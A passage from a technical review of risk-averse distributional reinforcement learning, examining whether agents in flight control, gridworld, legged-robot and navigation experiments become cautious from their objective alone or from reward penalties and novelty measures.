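The experiment also did not test an agent with a hand-designed penalty. An engineer worried about stalls could have subtracted points whenever the angle of attack, which the agent already observes, passed, say, 12°. A risk-neutral agent trained this way might have held the same 10° and followed ordinary commands just as well. Going by the published formula, the authors are right that they got the behaviour without reward shaping, but the experiment does not show that shaping would have worked less well.

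### Where the uncertainty comes from

The yard robot slips at random, but the simulated aircraft itself is predictable. Its sensors are perfect, and the authors describe no turbulence. The same physical state and the same control movements always lead to the same next state. A stall is therefore more like a hole in the ground than a slippery ledge, because the wing always stalls under certain conditions and never under others. Why, then, would the return distribution be wide near a stall?

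There are at least four possible sources of spread, and they don't all encourage caution.

The commands are random, so the agent can't foresee the next one. If the command suddenly changes by 20°, the agent loses points however well it flies. This randomness widens the return distribution of every action by a similar amount, so it gives the agent little reason to prefer a gentle action to a harsh one.

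**Unobserved airspeed and altitude.** The force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so the elevator has less than half the effect at 60 metres per second that it has at 90. The agent does not observe its speed, so the same seven observations and elevator angle can lead to different results. Seres points out that the missing information looks to such an agent like randomness in the environment. The thrust controller keeps the speed fairly constant in normal flight, so this apparent randomness should matter mostly in steep climbs, which is where caution is useful.

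The policy varies its actions at random during training, which could also widen the return distribution close to a stall. Small differences in elevator angle may matter a great deal there, though they matter little in level flight. This random variation stops after training, when the agent always takes the middle of its action distribution.

The last source is error in the critic, which was trained on few steep climbs. The experiment did not test the separate question of whether critics tend to predict more spread in unfamiliar states.

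If returns near a stall are unpredictable mostly because the agent lacks an airspeed sensor and explores randomly, then adding the sensor or reducing the exploration would shrink the penalty that a risk-averse objective puts on steep climbs, even though the wing would still stall at the same angle. An agent with the sensor might fly more safely because it could control the aircraft better, but risk aversion would contribute less to its safety. The experiment can't show how much each source of unpredictability matters, because nobody retrained the agents with one source removed at a time.

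### A conservative agent and a risky one

The closest thing to a follow-up is *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Homola, Li and van Kampen, 2025), from the same research group and using the same simulated aircraft. It replaces the Wang distortion with a simpler score, the mean return plus μ standard deviations. The "conservative" agents start with μ = −1 and the "risky" agents with μ = 1, so the risky agents favor uncertain returns. Ordinary DSAC, which has no such term, is the risk-neutral comparison.

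The design has an important difference from the earlier experiment. The value of μ shrinks steadily and reaches zero after 125 of the 250 training flights. For the second half of training, all the DSAC agents pursue the same risk-neutral objective. Any lasting difference between them has to come from what they learned, and which situations they met, during the first half. (The printed pseudocode would set a negative μ to zero from the start, which would make the conservative agent identical to DSAC. The large differences in the results suggest that this is a misprint.)

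The tracking error in the table is the average error as a percentage of the largest commanded angles, except for sideslip, where it is a percentage of 5°. "Crash-free" means the agents had stopped leaving the permitted range of flight.

| Agent | Tracking error | Crash-free after about | Oscillation near stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.95% | 25 flights | Middle |
| Risk-neutral DSAC | 5.95% | No figure given | Most |
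| Risky | 9.36% | 125 flights | Least |
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | 23.53% | 250 flights | Not compared |

The conservative agents did best on most measures. They tracked better than risk-neutral DSAC, by a statistically significant margin, and learned faster. After 100 flights, their average return was −399, against −626 for DSAC. By the end of training, the averages were −253 and −308, a difference that could be due to chance. The conservative agents also had the lowest tracking error in five tests with unfamiliar conditions, such as gusts and thin air, and in seven with faults, such as ice on the wings or a jammed rudder.

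The crash figures are perhaps the most interesting result, because changing the objective usually does little to make training itself safe, but here it seems to have helped. The risky agents stopped crashing at about the time their bonus for uncertainty ran out, which suggests that the bonus had been causing the crashes. The text includes no crash figure for the comparison that would matter most, between conservative and risk-neutral agents.

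In routine flight, the conservative agents stopped about 3° short in turns with a commanded roll of 30°, but they held their pitch more precisely than the risk-neutral and risky agents, which reached the full angle. Homola and colleagues suggest that the conservative agents keep to actions that have worked before, even when better ones are available.

### A penalty for leaving the envelope

These agents learned from a penalty as well as from tracking error. The designers ended a training flight if the altitude fell below 100 metres, the pitch exceeded 60° in either direction or the roll exceeded 75°. They then subtracted 200 points for every second left in the flight.

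A penalty like this is hard to avoid when flights can end early, because all the rewards are negative. Without it, an agent that crashed at once would stop losing points and could outscore one that flew badly for 30 seconds. The worst possible tracking loses 100 points a second, and the penalty is twice that, so an agent never gains by crashing. The team chose the factor of two by trial and reports that these limits helped the agents learn faster.

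The penalty also adds variance to the return, which a risk-averse objective counts against an action. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of taking the aircraft out of the envelope with 20 seconds left, for a penalty of 4,000 points. Ignoring all other rewards, the average loss is 200 points and the standard deviation is about 870. A risk-neutral agent would subtract 200 points for the danger, while a conservative agent with μ = −1 would subtract about 1,070. Risk aversion makes the hand-set penalty about five times as strong in this example. The conservative agents' early safety is therefore evidence that risk aversion works well with a crash penalty, but much weaker evidence about risk aversion without one.

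The earlier experiment may have had a similar penalty. Under the published reward formula, no 30-second flight can return less than −3,000, and returns between −3,000 and 0 can't have a standard deviation much above 1,500. But Seres reports a spread of 6,170 for the ordinary agents with larger networks. Either that figure isn't the standard deviation of returns, or the simulator subtracted points that aren't in the formula, most likely as a penalty for ending a flight early. If there was such a penalty, the agents in the 2023 test had also learned from a reward in which a person had marked some states as bad, which would weaken the claim that they needed no domain knowledge.

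### Near the stall again

Homola and colleagues repeated the near-stall test with a 40° pitch command, twice the largest command in the training flights. The risk-neutral agents oscillated most, as they had in the earlier test, but the risky agents oscillated least and the conservative agents were in between. The order was the same when the team added a gust or ice on the wings.

This result casts doubt on the explanation Seres and colleagues gave. If an aircraft flies smoothly near a stall because its agent learned to avoid uncertain returns, an agent that learned to seek them should have flown worst. The experiments differ in several ways, including the risk measure and the fading of μ, so the second does not refute the first. But it shows that smooth flight near a stall is not enough to identify a risk-averse agent.

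The cautious agents in the two tests also behaved differently. The risk-averse agent in the first test did not follow the command and earned less return as a result. The conservative agents in the second followed the command more closely than the others and collected the most reward. Their critics also predicted the highest returns and the least spread, even while the aircraft oscillated. These agents had the lowest tracking error near the stall, but tracking error is a poor measure of safety when the command itself is dangerous. The agent that held its angle of attack at 10° in 2023 would have scored worse on it.

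Homola and colleagues offer two explanations for the oscillations. The first compares each policy to a controller with a *gain*, which sets how strongly it reacts to an error. In slow flight or thin air the control surfaces have less effect, so a strong reaction helps, and the risky agents seem to react most strongly. This explanation correctly predicts that the risky agents do worse when the air pressure on the control surfaces is high. It doesn't explain why the conservative agents also oscillated more than the risky ones after some faults at normal speed and altitude.

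The second explanation is that conservative agents get little practice in recovering from high angles of attack because they avoid them, so they may handle the aircraft badly when a command or a fault takes them there anyway. The team plotted the angles of attack that each kind of agent met during one training run. The risky agent met the widest range, including extreme angles, and the conservative agent met extremes less often than the risk-neutral one. One training run of each kind is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the way these agents gather their data. It also implies that the caution that kept the conservative agents from crashing in training could make them less safe in an emergency.

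Homola and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that the agent starts with a strong preference for uncertainty and gradually moves to an aversion to it. The agent would see the dangerous states first and learn to avoid them later. They leave this for future work. It would presumably mean accepting many crashes early in training, which is possible only in a simulator.

### Later work with learning in flight

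Other work from Delft has used risk-averse agents as components of larger controllers. In *Safe & Intelligent Control*, Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025) trained DSAC with a Wang distortion on the same aircraft, then let a second algorithm keep adjusting the controller during flight. They compared it with ordinary soft actor-critic, with and without the same adjustments.

Without the adjustments, the risk-averse agents tracked slightly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic. Their errors on three tasks were 22.5%, 13.4% and 18.7%, against 20.1%, 11.1% and 16.6%. They also varied more from run to run, the opposite of what Seres and colleagues had found. There were only three trained agents of each kind, and one DSAC agent was clearly worse than the other two, so the difference may not mean much.

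With the adjustments, the order reversed, and the DSAC version had the lowest error on all three tasks, at 11.3%, 2.9% and 3.0%. It also performed best when the elevator lost 70% of its effect or the ailerons lost 90%. Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen cite the earlier near-stall result as a reason for choosing DSAC, but they did not repeat that test. They also did not train a risk-neutral DSAC agent or state which value of ξ they used. The improvement could come from the distributional critic, risk aversion or a better match between the two algorithms.

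In the thesis *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) set out to combine the method of Homola and colleagues with the same kind of in-flight learning and test how well the combination copes with faults such as a shifted centre of gravity or a weakened elevator. The plan was to compare it with controllers that learn only before the flight, only during it, or in both stages with DSAC.

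## Has caution emerged from the objective alone in other tasks?

The aircraft is a difficult test case because it is hard to tell where the uncertainty in its returns comes from. Other researchers have changed the objective and left the reward alone in tasks with obvious dangers, such as a cliff on a grid or a high step in front of a walking robot. A risk-averse objective gives more weight to an existing penalty, such as the aircraft's crash penalty. An agent that avoids a cliff is therefore better evidence that caution can come from the objective alone if the reward does not penalize falling.

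### Cliffs on a grid

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) used a grid of two rows and five columns in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The short route follows a ledge, where the wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off at each step. Falling deducts no points but restarts the environment. The ledge route averages 4.8 points, and the longer route always returns 4.

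A crossing without a fall takes four steps and returns 6 points. If three of the squares are windy and a fall ends the attempt, the agent gets across 86% of the time and averages about 4.86 points, close to the published figure. Falling carries no penalty, but it forfeits the 10 points at the goal. The standard deviation would be about 2.8, and an agent that subtracts λ standard deviations from its mean return should stop using the ledge once λ exceeds about 0.31.

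The team trained risk-neutral agents (λ = 0) and risk-averse agents (λ = 0.5) in 30 runs. The risk-neutral agents learned to use the ledge, while the risk-averse agents learned to go round it and lost an average of 0.8 points a trip by doing so. Both had the same reward and way of exploring, so the objective must have caused the difference.

The way the agent measured spread also affected its learning. One version used the spread of a single network's quantiles, which early in training includes the network's own errors. Another compared two networks and counted only the variation they shared. Both learned the safe route, but the single-network version, which overestimated the randomness of its returns, took longer and fell more often while learning.

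Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, used a maze without even a forfeit. One cell gives a random reward with no penalty on average, and three risk-averse algorithms learned to avoid it. (An expectile is a generalized mean that can give shortfalls more weight than gains.) They also excluded the randomness of the agent's own choices from the risk measure, because an agent that counts its own exploration as a risk may stop exploring. Since the risky cell's only drawback is that its reward varies, the maze is a clean test of whether an agent avoids variable rewards, but weaker evidence about whether it avoids accidents.

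A slippery grid in Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, works in much the same way. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and a slippery square gives a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1 if all values are equally likely. The method has no distributional critic. In each state, it converts the estimated values of the available actions into shares that add up to one, and does the same with the target values it is learning towards. It then compares the two distributions using *optimal transport*, which finds the lowest-cost way to rearrange one into the other. An action's risk indicator is the amount its share has to change, divided by the total transport cost.

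The agent picks the action with the highest score, which is the action's value minus β times this indicator. In the paper's example, β is 0.5. The action with the highest value, 0.4, has an indicator of 0.62 and scores 0.09. The agent instead picks an action with a value of 0.3 and an indicator of 0.37, which scores about 0.115. The penalty makes the agent avoid actions whose estimates are still changing. Such actions often have widely spread returns, but they may also just be unfamiliar.

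Over 50 runs, the risk-averse agent visited slippery squares less often than agents using two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Its average return was also slightly higher, at −12.0 against −15.7 and −13.4.

The rewards in Shahrooei and Baheri's other two tasks mark the danger. They say their method needs no expert knowledge or predefined safety constraints, which is true of the risk indicator. In a cliff walk, the agent earns 101 points for reaching the goal and loses 49 for going over the cliff. The risk-averse agent failed about 22 times, against 73 for SARSA and 61 for Q-learning. (The article's text puts the reductions at 35% and 30%, but these counts imply 70% and 65%.) The counts must cover most or all of training, since they are too large for the last 20 episodes, over which the authors averaged the returns.

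The cliff walk also has traps, but these always carry the agent over the edge, so an agent trained on any sensible objective should learn to avoid them once it has found them. The lower failure count therefore probably reflects faster learning and safer exploration more than a different attitude to risk.

The benefit almost disappeared in the third task, where a rover cannot see obstacles directly. With the risk indicator, the rover hit them 5% less often than with ordinary SARSA in the easiest version and 1% less often in a harder one, where its return was also lower. In the largest version, the two methods had the same number of collisions. The authors suggest that the risk indicator becomes unreliable when different states look alike to the agent.

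Two other papers repeat the cliff walk with exponential utility, the idea behind the entropic measure. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty for a fall is 30 points and the agent sometimes slips. Risk-neutral agents walk beside the cliff. Agents with a strong aversion to risk choose routes further away, and agents with a very weak aversion can behave like risk-neutral ones. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026), the penalty is 10 points, and the same algorithm avoids the cliff or stays close to it depending on the sign of its risk parameter. Both papers show that the objective can change the route, but in both the designer had already set a penalty for falling.

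### A robot that refuses to climb

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) tries the idea on ANYmal, a four-legged walking robot. The robot gets reward for following speed commands and staying upright, and loses reward for using energy and for collisions, with a larger penalty for harder impacts. The main version uses a Wang distortion, and an operator can adjust the trained robot's caution while it walks. Schneider and colleagues make a more modest claim than the one for the aircraft. They say their method removes the need for *additional* reward tuning, beyond what any walking robot requires.

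In a simulated obstacle course, the agent walked slowly with the cautious setting and got down a steep staircase safely every time. It would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. With the bold setting, it attempted every obstacle. It usually got over the barrier, but it fell on most trips down the stairs and often crashed into the pit.

In a larger simulated test, with 72 robots on each patch of terrain, robots with more cautious settings again had fewer episodes end early and followed the speed command less closely. Even so, they generally earned more return on the original reward. However, the team trained only one policy per method for this test, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

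The team then commanded the real robot to walk up steps of two heights, in 45 tries. The published percentages imply eight tries per setting at the lower step, 27 cm, and seven at the higher one, 41 cm. (The text gives these numbers the other way round, and the results table labels the cautious setting −1.5 where the paper's formula would make it +1.5.)

At the higher step, the cautious robot refused six times out of seven and failed once. The neutral and bold robots tried to climb every time and never succeeded. Even with so few tries, a difference of six refusals to none is very unlikely to be chance. At the lower step, the cautious robot refused twice, failed four times and succeeded twice. The bold robot never refused, failed three times and succeeded five times. The neutral robot did worst, with six failures and one success. So caution helped at the step the robot could not climb, but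 it did not reduce failures compared with the bold setting at the step the robot could climb with enough effort.

Schneider and colleagues are also the only team in this group to compare their agents with agents trained on rewards adjusted for caution. In their setup, agents trained with DSAC, the algorithm from the aircraft experiments, failed to learn to walk properly, so success with one distributional algorithm does not guarantee success with another.

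In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. They first trained a teacher policy that had perfect information about its surroundings, then trained a student policy to copy it using images from a depth camera. In one task the robot reaches for a target while an obstacle moves at random, and in the other it picks up a cube. The reward penalizes accidents in both tasks.

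Success rates were similar to those of risk-neutral agents. But when the team ran each setting 800 times with the cube near the limit of the robot's reach, the cautious settings had better returns in the worst fifth of attempts, while the bold ones had a higher average return. With the bold settings, the robot grasped the cube sooner and so spent longer collecting points at the goal, but its grip was sometimes poor.

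The effect weakened at the most extreme settings in both directions. Groom and colleagues also couldn't train a working CVaR policy for the cube task. They list their dependence on shaped rewards as a limitation, and the cube task's reward has about ten weighted terms. An objective can add caution to such a reward, but it is hard to attribute that caution to the objective alone.

*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (Patel and Ruszczyński, 2026) trains an underwater robot that collects data and must decide when to go and transmit it, with some risk of destruction at every step. The algorithm samples two possible next states and gives extra weight to the worse one. If the yard robot scored its short route by the worse of two trips, the probability of a fall in that calculation would be 0.19 instead of 0.1. The route would score 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 20 = 4.3, so the robot would take the detour,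 which scores 5. In 300 environments that the underwater robot had not seen in training, giving extra weight to the worse state reduced the spread on the bad side of the outcomes. It also improved the average outcome whenever the training simulator was inaccurate.

### A separate cost for violations

Some methods called risk-sensitive get their information about danger from a signal other than the reward. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. The robot's ordinary cost depends only on its progress towards the goal. A second signal, the violation cost, records when the robot hits an obstacle or enters a restricted area, and the method applies CVaR to that signal.

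The designer has listed the dangerous places, so the robot does not have to work them out from its returns. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020) had already described both kinds of penalty in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*. Some require a list of danger areas, and another penalises only the variance of the reward.

Over 100 test episodes, the risk-averse robot reached 448 goals, against 239 for a version with no violation term and 329 for one that used the average violation cost. Its average violation cost was 0.05, the same as for the version with no violation term. The abstract reports fewer collisions, but in these figures the violation cost fell only relative to the number of goals reached, which is not the usual sign of caution.

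The network learns by reducing a loss that combines prediction errors and risk. As published, the risk part depends on violation costs stored from earlier experience, not on the network's current weights. Changing the weights would not reduce the risk part, so it is unclear how that part could teach the robot to avoid anything. The test episodes used five random seeds, but the paper does not report training each version more than once, so the extra goals might just reflect a better training run.

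### More caution, more collisions

A risk-averse objective can also make an agent less safe. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a simulated boat to reach a goal among obstacles and currents that it could not see. In one comparison, they trained the boat with a risk-neutral objective and made it risk-averse only after training, by having it choose actions according to the CVaR of the critic's predictions.

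With α = 0.25, the success rate fell from 92.7% to 30.7% in the easiest setting and from 73.3% to 17.3% in the hardest. In the easiest setting, about 1% of attempts ran out of time, so nearly all the failures were collisions or departures from the permitted area. Successful trips took 83 seconds on average, up from 35. The boat seems to have hesitated or wandered, which would have given the currents more time to push it into something.

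The authors' explanation is that the lowest quarter of the return distribution leaves out too much information. The timing of the change may also matter. Unlike DSAC's critic, this one had learned to predict returns for a boat that acts risk-neutrally after its next move. A boat that uses those predictions to choose a careful move at every step is therefore always assuming that its later moves will be bolder than they are.

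Other results in the paper suggest that experience in training matters too. The paper's method gives the quantiles random weights early in training, so the boat tries actions that suit many attitudes to risk. At α = 0.5, this boat succeeded 94.7% of the time in the easiest setting, compared with 54.7% for the ordinary one. At α = 0.25, it succeeded only 8.7% of the time. In a separate drone task, where ordinary agents had trained with many values of α, their best fixed setting was 0.5, which is moderately risk-averse.

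The boat may also have had no safe alternative. The agents on the grids could choose a risk-free route, but a boat among hidden currents takes some risk whichever way it turns. If every action could lead to a very low return, small errors in the critic's lowest quantiles can determine which action looks best.

### The results side by side

Each pair of figures in the table gives the risk-averse agent's result first and a risk-neutral agent's second. For Shahrooei and Baheri, the risk-neutral agent is SARSA. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

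| Task | Does the reward charge for the accident? | Risk measure | Runs | Safety | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and colleagues: windy ledge | No, but a fall forfeits 10 points | Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | 30 | Took the safe route | 4 / 4.8 |
| Luo and Delage: maze | No | Expectile, CVaR | – | Took the safe route | – |
| Shahrooei and Baheri: slippery grid | No | Transport indicator | 50 | Fewer slippery squares | −12.0 / −15.7 |
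| Shahrooei and Baheri: cliff with traps | Yes, 49 points | Transport indicator | 50 | 22 / 73 failures | 88.0 / 72.5 |
| Shahrooei and Baheri: hidden obstacles | Yes, 10 points | Transport indicator | 50 | 2,663 / 2,806 collisions | −150 / −155 |
| *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*: cliff | Yes, 30 points | Exponential utility | – | Stayed further from the edge | – |
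| *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*: cliff | Yes, 10 points | Exponential utility | – | Avoided the cliff | – |
| Schneider and colleagues: simulated walking | Yes, by force of impact | Wang | 1 | Fewer early endings | Higher when cautious |
| Schneider and colleagues: real steps | Yes, by force of impact | Wang | 15 tries per setting | 5 / 13 failed climbs | – |
| Groom and colleagues: picking up a cube | Yes | Wang | 800 tests per setting | Better worst fifth of returns | Lower average than when bold |
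| Enwerem and colleagues: reaching goals | Yes, as a separate cost | CVaR | 100 tests | 0.05 / 0.05 violation cost | 448 / 239 goals |
| Zhang and colleagues: boat, easiest setting | Probably | CVaR, after training only | 150 tests | 31% / 93% success | −117 / 76 |

The entry for the boat says "probably" because its average return fell well below zero when most trips ended in collisions.

Only three of the twelve rows have no penalty for the accident. In two of those, the maze and the slippery grid, the danger is just a varying reward. The windy ledge is the one case where an agent learned to avoid a real accident that carried no penalty, and even there the agent lost the goal reward if it fell. None of these agents avoided an accident that left the agent's return unchanged and, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, a risk measure would give them no reason to.

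The grid experiments have many runs and consistent results, but the grids are so small that a designer can work out in advance which route each objective should favour. These experiments mainly confirm that the algorithms do what their formulas imply. The robot experiments involve dangers that are harder to predict, but they provide less evidence. Schneider and colleagues trained one policy per method for their simulated comparison, and their 45 tries at two steps are the only test on a physical robot.

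Like the aircraft tests, most of the experiments lack a risk-neutral agent with a larger penalty for the accident. In the two exponential-utility cliff walks, adding one would have required changing only a number already in the reward.

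## Is the agent cautious in situations it has never met?

The agents on the windy ledge learned to avoid falls by falling during training, but a deployed agent will also meet situations that were not in its training. A risk-averse objective will help in these situations only if the critic predicts widely spread returns for unfamiliar states as well as for unpredictable ones, which Seres and colleagues assumed it does.

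### Why the critic can be confident and wrong

The critic learns its quantiles only from the returns in its stored experience. It still outputs quantiles for a state missing from that experience, but these depend on how the network extrapolates from the states it was trained on.

Suppose the yard robot has crossed dry concrete ten thousand times, for a return of 10 each time, and has never met ice. Its critic now predicts 10 at every quantile for concrete. If the network represents ice much like concrete, the critic will predict 10 at every quantile for ice too. CVaR and the Wang measure both score that prediction as 10 at every setting, so making the robot more risk-averse changes nothing. The network might also extrapolate erratically and predict a wide spread for ice, but then the robot would be cautious only by luck.

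The spread of the critic's predicted returns can include some of the network's own error, as Clements and colleagues found early in training. But the loss does not make that error larger in less familiar states.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a task that involves no chance. An agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Naming the digit correctly earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The eleventh action, equivalent to asking for help, always gives 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing. Asking for help is then the sensible choice, but a single network trained on the digits chose it less than 2% of the time. The same image and action always give the same reward, so a method that guards against chance has nothing to guard against, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect it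 to guess like any other method.

They did not run a distributional critic on the clothing, so this claim rests only on reasoning about how such critics learn. The closest experimental evidence comes from a driving task.

### A hazard seen too few times

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) simulated a car on a grid with 64 open cells. The car loses 1 point per step, gains 40 for reaching the goal, and loses 8 if it crashes, which ends the drive. An 8-step shortcut crosses three hazard cells, each with a one in ten chance of causing a crash. About 27% of drives on the shortcut crash, but it still averages 20.4 points. A 26-step detour always scores 14.

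The agents cannot explore. They plan from a fixed record in which every ordinary cell appears 1,000 times and every hazard cell appears only k times, with k between 1 and 50. Three agents use this record differently:

- The risk-neutral agent takes the recorded share of crashes in each cell as the true probability and maximises its average return.
- The second agent uses the same estimates but maximises the CVaR of its return, with α = 0.1.
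- The third agent also maximises CVaR, but replaces each estimate with a *credal set*, the set of all crash probabilities that are plausible given the record. It plans for the worst probabilities in its sets.

A crash probability counts as plausible if it makes the record at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After k visits without a crash, the best-fitting probability is zero, which makes the record certain, while a crash probability of p gives the record a probability of (1 − p)^k. The largest plausible crash probability is therefore 1 − 0.15^(1/k).

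| Visits to a hazard cell | Chance that none of them was a crash | Single estimate if none was | Top of the credal set if none was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 43% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 12% | 0 | 0.09 |

Löhr and colleagues drew 150 records for each k and drove each planned route 1,000 times. The risk-neutral agent kept driving through the hazard. The second agent also drove through it while its record was short, because a route with no recorded crashes has no bad tail for CVaR to penalise. The third agent never crashed at any k. The two risk-averse agents have the same objective, so the difference in their behaviour must come from the credal set.

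The result was similar on a larger map, with 8,126 open cells and a crash probability of 1.2% in each hazard cell. The agent with single estimates took the shortcut at every visit count up to 67. At 90 visits it still took the shortcut for 73% of the records, and it was safe only from 167 visits. The agent with credal sets took the detour from the first visit.

A distributional critic trained on the same record would probably fail as the second agent did. If the record contains no crashes, the critic's lowest quantiles won't reflect any. Using the second agent to represent such a critic favors the critic, because the agent finds the exact best CVaR policy for its estimates, while a neural network only approximates it.

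However, the experiment is an easy test of caution, because the unfamiliar cells are also the dangerous ones. The third agent would have avoided a safe shortcut too. By the same formula, it would still have taken the detour even after 50 visits without a crash. Its caution also depends on having a familiar alternative. The detour passes through 25 ordinary cells, and after 1,000 visits to each, their worst plausible crash probabilities add up to 4.6%. If the agent had visited every cell on the map only 20 times, that figure would be about 91%, and the detour would look more dangerous than the shortcut.

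Löhr and colleagues found the same weakness in risk-averse training outside reinforcement learning. In a simulated hospital, a program decides whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. It loses 20 points for sending home a patient with sepsis, the largest penalty for any mistake. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the team varied the number of these patients in the training data from none to 120. A network trained to reduce its worst losses avoided the catastrophic mistakes when the data included at least some of these patients, but did as badly as an ordinary network when it included none. The program with credal sets performed about equally well regardless of how many were included.

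### Measuring unfamiliarity

The car could count its visits to each cell, but an agent with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice. It needs another measure of how much it knows about its current situation.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different starting weights. Training makes the networks agree where there are plenty of examples. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, so their disagreement can measure ignorance. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards in the digit task, then built a policy over 100 rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws N of the networks, finds the k of them that predict the least reward for the current policy, and adjusts the policy to do better under those k. The policy is very cautious with k = 1 and N = 20, while setting k = N makes it maximise the average prediction.

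All the networks have learned that asking for help gives a reward of 0.25 whatever the image, so they still predict about 0.25 for a picture of a boot. For each of the other actions, at least one network is likely to predict less. When the algorithm built a separate policy for each image, the agent at its most cautious setting asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of a set of handwritten letters, but only 2% of new digits. The letters it did not ask about were mostly ones that look like digits, such as *o* and *s*.

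When a single policy had to cover all the clothing images at once, the figure fell from 89% to 29%. In that case, the algorithm picks the network with the worst average over thousands of images, and a network that is badly wrong about one boot may be right about the next. The agent's caution therefore depends on whether it prepares for a separate worst case in each situation or for one worst case overall.

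In another version of the task, asking for help pays off only when a signal shows that help is available. The cautious policies asked for help much more often than the others when it was available and never when it was not, so the agents had not simply learned to take the same safe action every time.

The team also tried a driving game in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road afterwards. The training data clearly showed a reward for driving fast on the road and included no collisions there. Policies based on the average prediction drove at full speed nearly all the time. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road.

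These agents also need a familiar safe option. When the team added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, agents with cautious settings asked for help no more often than the others. The networks had been trained on too few examples for their predictions to agree that asking for help reliably gives a reward of 0.25. With 10% of the digits, the cautious settings had a stronger effect on asking for help than with the full set.

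Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not tell their algorithm which actions were safe in each task. But the agent must already know how its actions change the state, so only the rewards can be uncertain. The method also works through every state in a table. Training the networks for one experiment with digits took about 50 hours on a graphics processor.

Ensembles can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells and then showed them other medical images. A useful measure of uncertainty should be higher for the new images. When a blood cell image was paired with a retina scan, the uncertainty of an ensemble of ten networks was higher for the scan only 9% of the time. For breast scans the figure was 4%, and guessing would give 50%. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the same method scored above 90%. The networks in an ensemble share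 their data and design, so they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The team's own method compares each new image with the training examples directly. It takes the network's internal representation of the image and adds up how much similar training data there is, with closer examples counting for more. Call this total e. The credal set contains every distribution p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the local estimate p̂, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, satisfies

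KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α)/e,

where α is the plausibility threshold. With a tenth of the evidence, the limit is ten times as high. This method scored over 98% on both kinds of scan. It still relies on the network to represent unfamiliar things differently from familiar ones, so ice that looks exactly like concrete would defeat it too.

### Turning up caution when a state is new

A cheaper approach is to add a novelty signal to an existing distributional agent. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, did this with DSAC, the algorithm from the aircraft experiments. They use a network f with random weights that never change, and train a second network g to reproduce its outputs in the states the agent visits. The error

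u(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

shrinks in states that come up often and stays large in unusual ones. After rescaling the error by its running average, they set the CVaR level to α = e^(−u). An agent in a thoroughly familiar state is nearly risk-neutral. At u = 1 it considers the worst 37% of returns, and at u = 2 the worst 14%.

On a simulated two-legged robot crossing rough ground, this agent had the lowest failure rate throughout training. By the end, it fell about a quarter as often as a risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with a fixed α, though two of the fixed-α agents earned slightly higher returns. On a four-legged robot whose weight and grip changed between episodes, the adaptive agent earned at least 14% more than any other agent. Each result is an average over five training runs.

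The team argues that no fixed α suits every condition, and supports this with tests on a windy grid beside a pool of lava. The best α there was 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the wind, but they ran only 100 episodes per setting. Where the gap was widest, failure rates ranged from 34% to 49%, about the range chance alone would produce among ten equally good settings. The robot results are better evidence for adapting α.

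The novelty signal changes how much of the return distribution the agent considers, but it does not widen the distribution, so it does not solve the problem of the confident critic. If the critic predicts a return of 10 with certainty for ice, the worst 14% of that prediction is still 10. Schubert and colleagues also say that they use the signal only to update the policy network, so after training, a robot would not become more careful just because a state is new.

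The argument is that an agent penalised for failing learns to avoid failure, so the states it rarely visits are likely to be near failures. This is plausible for a walking robot that loses 100 points whenever it falls, but states can also be rare because the agent never explored them. In the worst training runs on the four-legged robot with constant weight and grip, the agent stayed cautious and explored little. The conservative aircraft agents had similarly narrow experience.

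### When the reward leaves something out

The cases so far assume that the reward is correct and that the agent is unsure what will happen or how much reward an action will bring. But a designer can also forget to penalise something, and then a return distribution won't help the agent avoid it, even with unlimited data, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid.

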